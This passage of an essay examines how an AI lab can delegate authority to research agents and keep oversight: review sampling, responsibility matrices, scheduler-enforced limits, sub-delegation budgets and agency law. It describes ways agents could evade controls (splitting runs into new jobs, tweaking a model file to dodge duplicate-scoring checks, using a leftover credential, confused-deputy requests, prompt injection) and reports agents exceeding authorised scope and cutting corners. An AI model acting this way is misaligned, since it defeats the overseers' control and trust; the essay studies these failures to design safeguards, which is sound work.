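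The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents in this way rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who also quotes an employee on the "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, such pressure should shift real authority to the agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint inside the company. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and review takes 20%, even instant writing can make the project only five times faster. Any further gain has to come from faster review, so managers will be tempted to cut back on review.

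### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic has also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users approve its actions as it works, but they can turn on automatic approval for all of them. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reproduces the main findings, reports that new users choose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

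This only partly fits the prediction that people stop paying attention. Experienced users stop approving each step, but their interruptions suggest that many still watch and step in when something looks wrong. They may have more real authority than a new user who clicks "approve" 50 times without reading. But the averages could combine two groups, one that watches closely and one that has stopped looking. Experienced users may also differ from new ones in other ways, such as by working on projects that are easier to undo.

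On the most complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses are useful, but they can't replace human checks, because an agent that misunderstands its task may not recognize that it needs to ask. People also have less chance to catch the mistake as the agent works longer between stops. Among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months.

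Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division of real authority is probably sensible for much ordinary software. It is less reassuring in research, where a decision about how to do the work, such as how to score hedged replies, can reverse the conclusion.

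### Fewer approvals

The simplest remedy is to ask people to approve less. The engineer who has two minutes for each of her 60 daily code changes could stop approving the 48 that affect only the project's own files. She would then have ten minutes for each of the other 12. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would give up formal authority over decisions she barely controlled in exchange for a higher *E* on the rest. If *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for those 12 changes, the agents' real authority over them falls from 81% to 45%.

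Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal should keep the decisions that matter a lot to her, those where she can't trust the agent, and those she already understands well. They note that companies usually centralise decisions that affect the whole firm, such as advertising, and let divisions handle their own purchasing. This fits the limits already set for the sycophancy project.

They also find a benefit in overloading managers. A manager with too many subordinates interferes less, which gives the subordinates more reason to show initiative, and in their model the best-run organisations always have some overload. This benefit matters less here because AI agents probably don't become discouraged when a person rejects their proposals. If so, overloading reviewers reduces a laboratory's control without increasing initiative, and the laboratory should give its reviewers a lighter load than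 a company would give managers of people.

The drawback is that nobody examines the decisions that leave the list. Dropping approvals is much safer if the laboratory also samples those decisions.

### Random samples

Suppose the agents carry out 1,000 small runs, 50 of which contain an error. The engineer reviews a random 5% and notices 60% of the errors in the runs she reviews. Each error then has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of coming to light, so the chance that she finds at least one is

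1 − (1 − 0.03)^50 = 78%

That is a useful result for about 50 reviews, but on average she finds only 1.5 of the 50 errors. She also reviews the runs after they finish, so even the errors she finds have already wasted computing time. The next table gives her chance of finding at least one error for other numbers of errors and sample sizes.

| Share reviewed | 1 error | 10 errors | 50 errors | Errors left out of 50, on average |
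|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 26% | 78% | 48.5 |
| 10% | 6% | 46% | 95% | 47 |
| 20% | 12% | 72% | 99.8% | 44 |

Sampling can show that a problem is common, but it is poorly suited to preventing a single disaster. If one of the thousand runs deletes another team's data, a 5% sample has a 3% chance of both including that run and revealing the deletion, and by then the data will be gone.

The catch rate matters as much as the sample size. If the errors are subtle and the engineer notices only 10% of them, her chance of finding at least one of the 50 falls from 78% to 22%. People could easily mistake her not reporting any errors for evidence that the work is sound.

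Finding one error can be more useful than the calculation implies, because copies of the same model tend to repeat their mistakes. If the engineer finds that one script mislabels hedged replies, she can search every other run for the same mistake and may fix dozens of cases at once.

The sample has to be random, and the agents shouldn't know in advance which runs it will include. At Anthropic, the 50 cases that software ranks highest each week go to people. This is a sensible way to find serious cases of the kinds the software can detect, but it won't reveal the kinds the software misses. A laboratory needs some random sampling and some ranking, and it can sample expensive runs more heavily than cheap ones.

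### Review after the fact

People can also review every decision of a certain kind after the agents have begun to carry it out. Aghion and Tirole call a version of this contingent delegation. The agent starts a project without approval, and the principal can still stop it at a cost. She therefore intervenes only when letting the project continue would lose her more than that cost, which leaves the agent with real authority over smaller matters. For example, if stopping a training run halfway wastes $3,000, the research lead should let it finish if a better method would gain her $1,000, but stop it if the better method would gain her $10,000.

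Reviewing the agents' decisions afterward works only if the engineer looks in time and can undo them. The agents can use up to $50,000 of computing time in a week, so a review every Friday could come after all of it is gone. If they use it at an even rate, a daily review would limit the exposure to about $7,000. Small runs suit later review because stopping one ends most of the harm. Sharing a result outside the team doesn't, because the disclosure can't be undone. Merging code falls between the two. The engineer can reverse a bad change in the morning, but she can't recover other teams' runs that failed overnight.

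A decision that is both important and irreversible still needs approval in advance, and the laboratory should find out whether that approval involves any real checking. This can't be judged from the approval rate, because a head of research who approves 99% of requests may be receiving excellent proposals or may have stopped reading them. A better test is to mix deliberately faulty requests in with the real ones, with a safeguard that stops them from running if she approves them. If she rejects 12 out of 20, her catch rate is about 60%, although with so few requests the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. The test also gives her a reason to keep reading. That is the useful part of Athey and colleagues' idea of a biased AI, and the laboratory gets it without making its research agents worse.

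## How detailed the matrix should be

An engineer can stop approving harmless code changes only if the matrix lists them separately from risky ones. More detail lets a laboratory match authority to each decision, but somebody has to write every extra row, keep it current and find it when a decision comes up. A broad row such as "run experiments" is easier to maintain, but it puts different kinds of decisions under one rule.

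### How the cells multiply

A laboratory's matrix with 40 kinds of decision and 12 parties has 480 cells. If four of the parties are AI agents, and the laboratory runs each on three model versions that it trusts to different degrees, those four columns become 12. The matrix then has 20 columns and 800 cells, without any new decisions or people. If the laboratory also divides every decision by three classes of data (public, internal and personal), the matrix has 2,400 cells.

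Computer security specialists call this problem "role explosion". In role-based access control, an administrator gives each employee a role, such as manager or analyst, with a fixed set of permissions. This works well while permissions depend only on the job. If they also depend on the time of day or on recent training, the administrator may need another role for every combination. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) calculate in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that *n* yes-or-no conditions have 2^*n* combinations, so ten conditions could require 1,024 roles. That is a worst case, since many combinations never occur. But Elliott and Knight (2010), in *Role Explosion*, call administering roles in large organisations a daunting task, which often falls to a small central team. Such a team is unlikely to know what each research project needs.

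### Rules in place of cells

One remedy is attribute-based access control, in which software grants or refuses each request by checking facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The same rule covers new nurse practitioners in the department once their job and department are on file.

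The same approach works for training runs. With two sizes of run, three classes of data and three places to write the output (the project's storage, shared storage or a live product), there are 18 combinations, and four agent columns turn these into 72 cells. Two rules could replace them all:

- An agent may launch a run alone if it takes up to 500 GPU-hours, uses no personal data and writes only to the project's storage.
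- The head of research must approve any other run.

Rules make it harder to see what anyone is allowed to do. Kuhn and colleagues point out that listing one person's permissions may require applying a large set of rules in exactly the order the system uses. A head of research who wants to know what an agent could do overnight can read down a column of cells, but she can't easily work it out from 60 overlapping rules.

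Their compromise is to build roles from the facts that rarely change and write rules for the rest, which can only take permissions away. If four of the ten conditions are stable, the organisation needs at most 16 roles and 64 rules, instead of 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules. A laboratory could treat each agent deployment as a role. Its column would list every permission the agent could ever have, and rules about cost, data and target system would narrow these case by case. This looks like the best design for research agents, because the column stays short enough to read.

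The rules are reliable only if the facts they use are accurate. Hu and colleagues explain that a file's attributes may come from its creator or from scanning software. If a research agent builds a dataset and labels it "no personal data", the agent has in effect set its own authority, so a person or separate software should assign the label. Some decisions also lack suitable attributes. A computer can measure the size of a run before it starts, but it can't look up whether a conclusion is sound, so the matrix still needs an ordinary row naming the person who accepts conclusions.

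### A model of the best number of rows

How many rows should a laboratory write? The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Suppose the sycophancy project has *n* rows. Treating unlike decisions alike costs *a*/*n* per quarter, through needless approvals and through harmful decisions that nobody checked, where *a* is the cost with a single row. Upkeep costs *k* per row, so the total is

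*a*/*n* + *k* × *n*

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at *n* = √(*a*/*k*). If *a* is $400,000 and *k* is $1,000, the best number is √400 = 20 rows. If the laboratory changes its agents' model four times a quarter instead of once, and has to reconsider every row each time, *k* might rise to $4,000, which would lower the best number to 10.

| Rows | Cost of treating unlike decisions alike | Total if a row costs $1,000 | Total if a row costs $4,000 |
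|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $80,000 | $85,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 40 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |

A laboratory doesn't need precise figures to use this. If its estimate of *a* is wrong by a factor of four, it will choose half or twice the best number of rows, which raises the total by only 25%.

The assumption that the cost falls as 1/*n* matters more. If large mismatches do disproportionate harm, the cost might fall as 1/*n*² instead, and the best number of rows would be the cube root of 2*a*/*k*, or about nine when each row costs $1,000.

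Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review, so automation could raise *a* as well as *k*. If both quadruple, the best number stays at 20, but the total rises from $40,000 to $160,000.

The formula wrongly treats rows as interchangeable. Choosing the evaluation (row 1) and changing it (row 3) have identical letters in the project's chart, so the laboratory could merge them without changing anyone's authority. Accepting a conclusion (row 9) and stopping the project (row 10) differ only in whether the computing manager is informed. These two mergers would cut the matrix from 12 rows to 10 with almost no change to anyone's role. A laboratory with too many rows should therefore look first for rows with the same people and limits.

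### Whether agents make detail cheap

Agents could do the upkeep that a detailed matrix needs. They could draft new rows, search for contradictions, and apply a proposed rule to last quarter's decisions to see which would have gone to a different approver. People rarely have time for that check, and it could reveal a bad rule before anyone relies on it.

Having agents draft and check the rows justifies only a somewhat more detailed matrix. If drafting and checking account for $600 of the $1,000 per row, and agents do both for free, the best number of rows rises from 20 to about 32. To justify 200 rows, upkeep would have to fall to $10 per row.

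The remaining $400 pays for work that the laboratory can't hand over so easily. The accountable owner has to understand the change before agreeing to it, and the people whose authority it changes have to learn about it. Agents can find two rows that conflict, but a person still has to choose which should prevail. A larger matrix also has more pairs of rows that could conflict, with 190 pairs among 20 rows and 496 among 32.

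The engineer can remember a 12-row matrix, but with 200 rows she would probably ask an agent which one applies. The agent's reading of the matrix would then determine which of its actions need her approval.

### Decisions that nobody foresaw

Suppose the agents in the sycophancy project find, while testing for something else, that another team's model sometimes repeats customers' email addresses. They would have to decide whether to stop the test, tell the other team, or delete the logs that now contain the addresses. No row in the project's matrix covers this, and a matrix with 100 rows probably wouldn't either. Such surprises are especially common in research because the next decision often depends on a result nobody has yet.

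Economists have a theory of agreements with gaps like these. In the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s, people leave gaps in a contract for three main reasons, and all of them apply to a matrix:

- They can't foresee every event, such as the leaked addresses.
- They can foresee some events but would spend too long writing rules for them, such as every way in which a training run might crash.
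- They can describe some events only in terms that an outsider couldn't verify, such as an agent's repeating a run "because the result was disappointing".

In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner of an asset decides how it is used when the contract doesn't cover something. They called this power the residual right of control. If a printer's contract covers 1,000 copies of a book and the publisher then wants a poster, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Ownership matters partly because it protects people who have invested their own money or effort from being forced to accept bad terms later. An AI agent has no such investment to protect, so the case for giving it residual control depends on its speed and its knowledge of the details.

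In a matrix, the default rule assigns this residual control. It specifies what happens to a decision that no row covers.

### Three default rules

Under "forbidden unless listed", a person must approve every unlisted decision before the agent can act. Access-control systems usually work this way. According to Hu and colleagues, they deny requests that don't satisfy the policy. Under "allowed unless listed", the agent makes unlisted decisions without approval, which gives it all the residual control. Under "ask when unsure", the agent decides whether to ask, so in practice it has residual control whenever it is confident.

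In an invented example, agents face 100 decisions in a quarter that the matrix doesn't list, five of which would do harm. Each review costs $150, and the reviewer catches every harmful decision she sees. Under an "ask when unsure" rule, the agents ask about 20 of the 100.

| Default rule | Cost of reviews | Total if each harmful decision loses $10,000 | Total if each loses $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
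| Forbidden unless listed | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Allowed unless listed | $0 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Ask when unsure, and the agents ask about four of the five | $3,000 | $13,000 | $4,000 |
| Ask when unsure, but the agents ask about only one of the five | $3,000 | $43,000 | $7,000 |

"Ask when unsure" works best if the agents recognise most harmful decisions. When the stakes are high and they recognise few, it is almost as bad as allowing everything. The figures leave out the time agents spend waiting for approval. Including it would make "forbidden unless listed" look worse.

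Software can apply the rule literally. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's instructions require it to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, and to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. This doesn't catch an agent that is confidently wrong, because it rates its uncertainty as low and proceeds without asking.

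In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents notice what they don't know. They put three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions into each of 300 software and database tasks. An agent could resolve these only by asking a simulated colleague. Four leading models of the time passed 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the problems themselves. The lower pass rates exaggerate how often the models missed problems, because missing one was enough to fail a task. The share of problems they asked about was 24–36% in the software tasks and 14–61% in the database tasks.

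The agents also discovered most of the problems while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of problems it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A laboratory therefore can't rely on agents to list their doubts at the start of a project. However, Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

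Newer models seem to ask clarifying questions more often, though not always useful ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

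Agents that are better at research aren't necessarily better at knowing when to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where only one task in each pair contained a reason not to act. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and this ability was largely independent of general skill at the tasks. Some agents noticed the problem too late, for example after cancelling a flight that they couldn't rebook as instructed. *LHAW* (2026) reports that some agents with incomplete instructions cut corners or removed restrictions, but not how often.

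Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing its choice to pause instead of assuming. But it also notes that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

### A default that depends on what the agent can undo

A laboratory doesn't have to use one default for everything. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, sort an agent's options into asking the user, searching for information, making a change that it can undo, and making one that it can't. They used these categories to train a small program that guides an agent's choices. It produced modest gains, and only in tests with fairly small models, but the categories themselves suit a default rule:

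- An agent may search for information wherever it already has access.
- It may make an unlisted change that it can undo, within the project's spending limits, if it records what it did.
- It may not make an unlisted change that it can't undo until a person approves.

In the case of the leaked email addresses, the agents could pause their test and look up who owns the other model. They couldn't delete the logs, which the other team might need as evidence. Telling the other team is also irreversible, so under this rule the agents would ask the research lead first.

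An agent should search first because it can resolve many doubts without asking a person. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) examined 19,022 steps in a benchmark of customer-service tasks and found that 89.1% concerned facts about the outside world that an agent could check for itself, such as a booking record, while the other 10.9% concerned something only the user could provide. The shares would probably differ in research, but an agent should still read the project plan before interrupting the lead.

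An agent can also keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. An agent with other work to do can sometimes gain by asking earlier, because the answer may arrive before that work runs out. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. The best choice depends on all the waiting questions, so a fixed uncertainty threshold for each agent can't be optimal. The paper's policy had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask, but the 864 test cases were invented and every answer in them was correct.

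This default still relies on the agent to recognise that a change is irreversible and that no row covers it. New decisions often resemble listed ones. If the agents train a small model to grade the replies, the run may fall well within the 500 GPU-hour limit in row 6, but it also changes the evaluation, which row 3 reserves for the lead. When two rows apply, the agents should follow the stricter one. Explicit instructions also help. On the PersonaCUABench tasks that required the agent to do something, agents asked a question 78% of the time when the user wanted to review first, compared with 16% when the user told the agent to act.

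### The example project with fewer and more rows

If the laboratory reduced the sycophancy project's 12 rows to four, the matrix might look like this. The numbers refer to the original rows.

| Coarse row | Covers | Who decides | Decisions that change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the project | 1, 2, 3 | Research lead | The agents lose the choice of training method (2) |
| Build the data and code | 4, 5 | Research engineer | The agents lose the choice among approved data sources (4) |
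| Run and score models | 6, 7, 12 | Research agents, up to 5,000 GPU-hours a week | The agents gain large runs (7) and repeated scoring (12) |
| Conclude and report | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Research lead | The lead takes over sharing results outside the team (11) |

Five of the 12 decisions go to a different decision-maker, mostly for the worse. The agents lose two choices that they handle well, but they could now use a whole week's computing time on one run, or score the same model repeatedly until they got a lucky result. The laboratory could give the third row to the engineer instead, but then every small run would have to wait for her, even in the middle of the night.

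A more detailed matrix might split five of the original rows, for a total of 17 rows. Each new row below covers one kind of decision taken from an original row, which otherwise stays the same.

| Old row | New row | Who decided before | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct a spelling mistake in a test question | Research lead | Research engineer |
| 5 | Merge code that affects only the project's own files and passes its tests | Research engineer | Research agents |
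| 6 | Repeat a finished run | Research agents | Research lead |
| 8 | Leave out a run that the computing system recorded as a machine failure | Research lead | Research engineer |
| 11 | Share a result with another team in the laboratory | Head of research | Research lead |

Four of these decisions move to someone with less authority, which saves time for more senior people. The decision to repeat a run goes to someone with more authority, because every repeat gives a weak method another chance to look good.

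Most of the new rows depend on facts that anyone can check, such as which files a change affects or what the computing system recorded. The spelling row is riskier because a language model's answers can shift with small changes in wording, so even an honest correction may alter the scores. The laboratory should leave that decision with the lead and adopt the other four rows, for a total of 16.

In the model above, going from 12 rows to 16 saves about $4,300 a quarter if each row costs $1,000 to maintain. If frequent model changes raise the maintenance cost to $4,000 a row, the four extra rows increase total costs by about $7,700 a quarter, and the laboratory would do better to keep the original 12 or merge the rows that already match.

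## Turning the matrix into enforced permissions

The sycophancy project's matrix has no effect until people or software apply it. Companies struggle to apply theirs even when everyone involved is human. EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* summarises a survey of more than 200 members of the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers. Nearly 90% had a delegation-of-authority policy, but only 40% said their organisations held regular training on updates to it. Respondents named tracking and enforcing the policy as a major challenge, and EY's press release, *Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release* (2025), describes enforcement as an area most companies could improve. EY doesn't report how often employees exceed their limits. Its respondents work in governance, so their companies are probably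 more likely than average to have a written policy.

An employee who has never read the policy may break it by accident. Software can refuse an agent's request even if the agent doesn't know the limit, so a laboratory can enforce part of its matrix without relying on training.

### From one cell to a log entry

Row 6 lets the research agents launch runs of up to 500 GPU-hours, within totals of 5,000 a week and 20,000 for the project. Suppose that at 2 a.m. one copy of the agent requests eight GPUs for 50 hours, or 400 GPU-hours.

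The copy needs its own identity. If it uses the research engineer's account, the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) will apply her limits, and the log will show that she launched the run. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly lend agents their own logins. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The project could have one account for the research agents' deployment and an identifier for each running copy.

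A credential is what the agent presents to prove it may use the account. The quickest option is a permanent key in a settings file, but anyone who copies the key gets the same access. A credential that expires after an hour is safer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens, which are small digital records that other software can verify. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which specifies what the agent may do for her and until when. The design extends existing standards for connecting online services, but the paper doesn't test it.

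The scheduler then compares the request with the rule. SchedMD's Slurm software counts in minutes, so the limit per run becomes 30,000 GPU-minutes, and the request for 24,000 passes. But if the agents have already used 4,700 GPU-hours that week, the run would bring the total to 5,100, over the weekly limit of 5,000. With a setting called "safe", Slurm holds the job. Without it, Slurm starts the job, then kills it and all the account's other GPU jobs when the total reaches 5,000, which could waste hundreds of GPU-hours.

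Finally, the scheduler records the request in a log that the agents shouldn't be able to edit. A useful entry includes the copy of the agent, its credential, the person who delegated the authority, the size of the run, the version of the rule and the outcome. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes a request from two industry coalitions for logs that distinguish human intent from agent execution. Here, the engineer may only have asked the agent to compare two methods, and the agent chose to use eight GPUs for 50 hours. Anyone investigating a wasteful run would need to know both.

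Row 7 needs one more step, because the head of research approves each large run separately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends that access for high-stakes work last only as long as the task. After the head of research approves a 2,000 GPU-hour run, the system could issue a credential for one run of that size, using the exact code she approved. With a more general credential, the agents could spend the 2,000 GPU-hours on something else.

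### Limits that look enforced but aren't

A rule can be correct in the matrix and wrong in the software. Slurm's documentation contains several ways for this to happen:

- Slurm doesn't enforce these limits until an administrator switches enforcement on.
- A limit on one model of GPU doesn't apply to a job that requests "a GPU" without naming the model, even if the job then gets that model.
- Slurm gradually forgets past use when it adds up an account's total. If the total halves every week and the agents use 5,000 GPU-hours a week, the recorded figure levels off at about 7,200. They would never reach the project's limit of 20,000. An administrator can turn this decay off for some limits.
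- The limit per run applies to a single job, so an agent could get around it by continuing the same training in a new job. The laboratory would need extra software to link the two.

The engineer can find most of these faults by submitting requests that the scheduler should refuse. She should repeat the test whenever someone changes the scheduler's settings.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is weaker

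A limit such as "never launch a run above 500 GPU-hours" is more reliable when the job scheduler enforces it than when it appears only in the agents' instructions, though writing it there is much easier. A written instruction relies on the model requesting the run to interpret and apply the limit. The model may misread the rule or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection). If agents consider an oversized run 1,000 times in a quarter and obey the limit 99% of the time, about ten such runs will start. A correctly configured scheduler would block all ten, including any prompted by a hidden instruction.

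South and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to resources, such as files, databases and tools, with precise rules that ordinary software enforces. Written instructions can add guidance about the task. The agents should still know about the 500 GPU-hour limit, or they'll waste time planning runs that the scheduler won't start.

A language model can help write the precise rules. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a user lets an agent use the folders for "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a formal policy that blocks a folder named "financials2023", and the user reviews it. If the policy blocks only that folder, the agent may be able to open next year's financial folder as soon as someone creates it, and a reviewer could miss this gap. A policy that lists the permitted folders and blocks everything else would avoid it.

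Enforcement also fails if the agent can bypass its permissions. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or use a credential someone left behind. In 2026, agents at more than one AI laboratory acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. In the sycophancy project, an agent that finds the engineer's key in an old settings file could launch a large run from her account, and the scheduler would accept it. Removing old keys is therefore part of enforcing row 6, even though they don't appear in the matrix.

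### What software can't enforce

Some rows are easier to enforce than others. This table covers five rows from the example project.

| Row | What software can enforce | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Change the evaluation | Only the research lead's account can edit the evaluation files | Whether the change is an improvement |
| 4. Add a source of training data | The agents' account can read only approved sources | Whether an approved source contains reworded test questions |
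| 5. Merge code | The repository accepts a change only after the engineer approves that exact version | Whether she read it |
| 9. Accept a conclusion | Only the lead's account can mark a finding as accepted | Whether the evidence supports it |
| 12. Score a trained model | The evaluator refuses a file it has already scored | Whether a slightly different file is really a new model |

Software can only partly enforce row 12. It can check whether two files are identical, which would have blocked the unchanged models that agents resubmitted in the study by Chen and colleagues. But an agent could get past this check by changing one of the model's millions of numbers, which makes the file different without affecting the model's behaviour. The limit of 200 scores for the whole project would still cap these resubmissions.

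Consultation is even harder to enforce. If the laboratory requires agents to consult a safety reviewer before they train on conversations with distressed users, the scheduler can hold the run until the reviewer's account records an opinion. But it can't determine whether the agent described the data accurately, whether the reviewer had time to think, or whether the agent considered the advice.

The programmer also has to decide what happens if the reviewer objects. A consulted party has no veto, so the scheduler should release the run once the objection is on record. If it holds the run until the reviewer is satisfied, the reviewer has a veto that isn't in the matrix. The laboratory might prefer that, but then it should change the reviewer's letter in the matrix. If it keeps the C, it could require the agent to attach a random sample of the conversations and answer each objection in writing,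 and the research lead could read some of these exchanges.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Sub-delegation is when an agent passes part of its task and authority to another agent. For example, the research lead gives an agent 500 GPU-hours to compare ten versions of a training method, and the agent starts a sub-agent for each version. If the software applies the 500 GPU-hour limit to each agent separately, the ten sub-agents can together use 5,000 GPU-hours, the whole project's weekly allowance. If each sub-agent starts ten more, those hundred agents can use 50,000 GPU-hours without any of them exceeding its own limit.

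To prevent this, a child agent must not receive any authority that its parent lacks, and the children's budgets together must not exceed what the parent has left. If the parent starts with a budget *B*, has spent *s*, and gives its *n* children budgets of *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B* − *s*

In the example, the parent might use its 500 GPU-hours like this:

| Event | Parent's remaining budget | Children's remaining budgets |
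|---|---|---|
| The lead gives the parent 500 GPU-hours | 500 | 0 |
| The parent spends 80 on a pilot run | 420 | 0 |
| It gives ten children 36 each | 60 | 360 |
| One child uses 20 and returns 16 | 76 | 324 |
| Another child gives 12 of its 36 to a child of its own | 76 | 324 |

The software must deduct the 360 GPU-hours as soon as the parent gives them to its children. If it waits until the children use them, the parent could use the same hours in the meantime.

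Fixed budgets can leave computing time idle. A child with 36 GPU-hours can't start a run that needs 40, even if another child has 16 to spare. The laboratory could instead give the family one shared account with a limit of 500 GPU-hours, but a faulty child might then use them all. A ceiling of, say, 100 per child would reduce that risk. The ten ceilings add up to 1,000, but total use still can't exceed the account's limit of 500.

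Permissions that don't run out, such as access to a file, need different treatment. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should pass on only the permissions its child needs for the subtask, never its full set. A child that grades the model's replies needs to read them, but not to launch runs or write to the training data. Withholding those permissions limits the damage if the child follows a malicious instruction in one of the replies.

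They suggest enforcing this with a token to which each holder can add restrictions. An existing design called a macaroon works roughly this way. Each new restriction changes the token's signature, and the next holder receives only the new signature, so it can't remove the restriction. For example, the parent agent might receive a token for the project's folder, restrict it to reading, and pass it to a child agent, which restricts it further to a single file.

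A token of this kind can't enforce the shared budget by itself. If a parent gives ten children copies of a token that permits 500 GPU-hours, each copy is valid for the full 500. The laboratory therefore also needs the scheduler to keep a running total for the whole family.

Permission to do a task shouldn't automatically include permission to delegate it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to do a task without being able to judge whether another agent can. They suggest separate rules on which permissions an agent may pass on, with an outside check where its judgement is in doubt. A simple version for the sycophancy project would let each research agent start up to ten child agents and forbid the child agents from starting any.

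An agent can also gain authority by asking an agent with more permissions to act for it. If the research agents can't edit the evaluation but a maintenance agent can, one of them might ask it to "fix a typo" in the scoring rules. The maintenance agent has valid credentials, so a system that checks only those will accept the edit. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The system should also check the authority of the agent that made the request.

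South and colleagues propose a partial remedy. The second agent sends back a precise list of the permissions it understands the request to include, and the user or the first agent approves the list before work begins. If the request involves changing the evaluation, a person should approve the list, because the first agent may have misunderstood its own authority.

When the laboratory stops a parent agent, it has to stop the child agents too. Tomašev and colleagues recommend cancelling credentials down the whole delegation chain as soon as monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. In the Slurm job scheduler, lowering an account's limit doesn't cancel jobs that are already running, so an engineer who sets the limit to zero in an emergency might wrongly believe that she has stopped everything. Deleting the account's registration cancels its running and waiting jobs immediately.

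Long delegation chains also make it harder to find out what happened. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the work it delegated and send a signed report up the chain. The report might give a quality score of 0.87 and usage of 5 GPU-hours. The laboratory can check the GPU-hours against the scheduler's records, but the score is only the judgment of the agent that delegated the work.

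They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. The first option makes little sense inside a laboratory, because an agent that owns nothing can't pay for the damage. The second is more useful. The research lead could require a renewal whenever a task would pass through a third level of agents.

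### Agents that deal with outsiders

A company that sells datasets can't see the laboratory's matrix. If a research agent orders a dataset without permission, the laboratory may still have to pay.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal (here, the laboratory) has given the agent, in words or by implication. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for it. Apparent authority can bind the principal even if the principal privately told the agent not to act. South and colleagues explain that this rule makes trade easier, because outsiders don't have to investigate every representative they deal with.

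Suppose the engineer lets an agent order three small datasets from a vendor, and the laboratory pays each time. A month later, the agent orders a $12,000 dataset on its own. No row of the matrix covers purchases, so the default rule for irreversible actions requires the agent to ask first, and without approval it has no actual authority to place the order. But the laboratory's earlier payments give the vendor some reason to believe that this order is authorized too. The vendor's case would be much weaker if a stranger's agent had claimed to represent the laboratory, since the laboratory would have done nothing to support the claim.

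Courts developed these rules for people, and it is uncertain how they will apply them to software that can't intend or consent to anything in the usual sense. They may not need these rules to hold an organization responsible for what its software does. In the chatbot case mentioned earlier, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, but the judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the airline responsible. A laboratory that blames its agent in a dispute with a vendor could be held responsible for the same reason.

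The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, offers some protection against mistakes. It recognises that automated systems can form contracts and encourages the parties to agree on procedures for detecting errors. Suppose the laboratory and the vendor agree to confirm every order total, and the agent orders 100 licences instead of 10. If the laboratory follows the procedure but the vendor skips a step that would have revealed the error, the laboratory may be able to avoid the consequences of the error.

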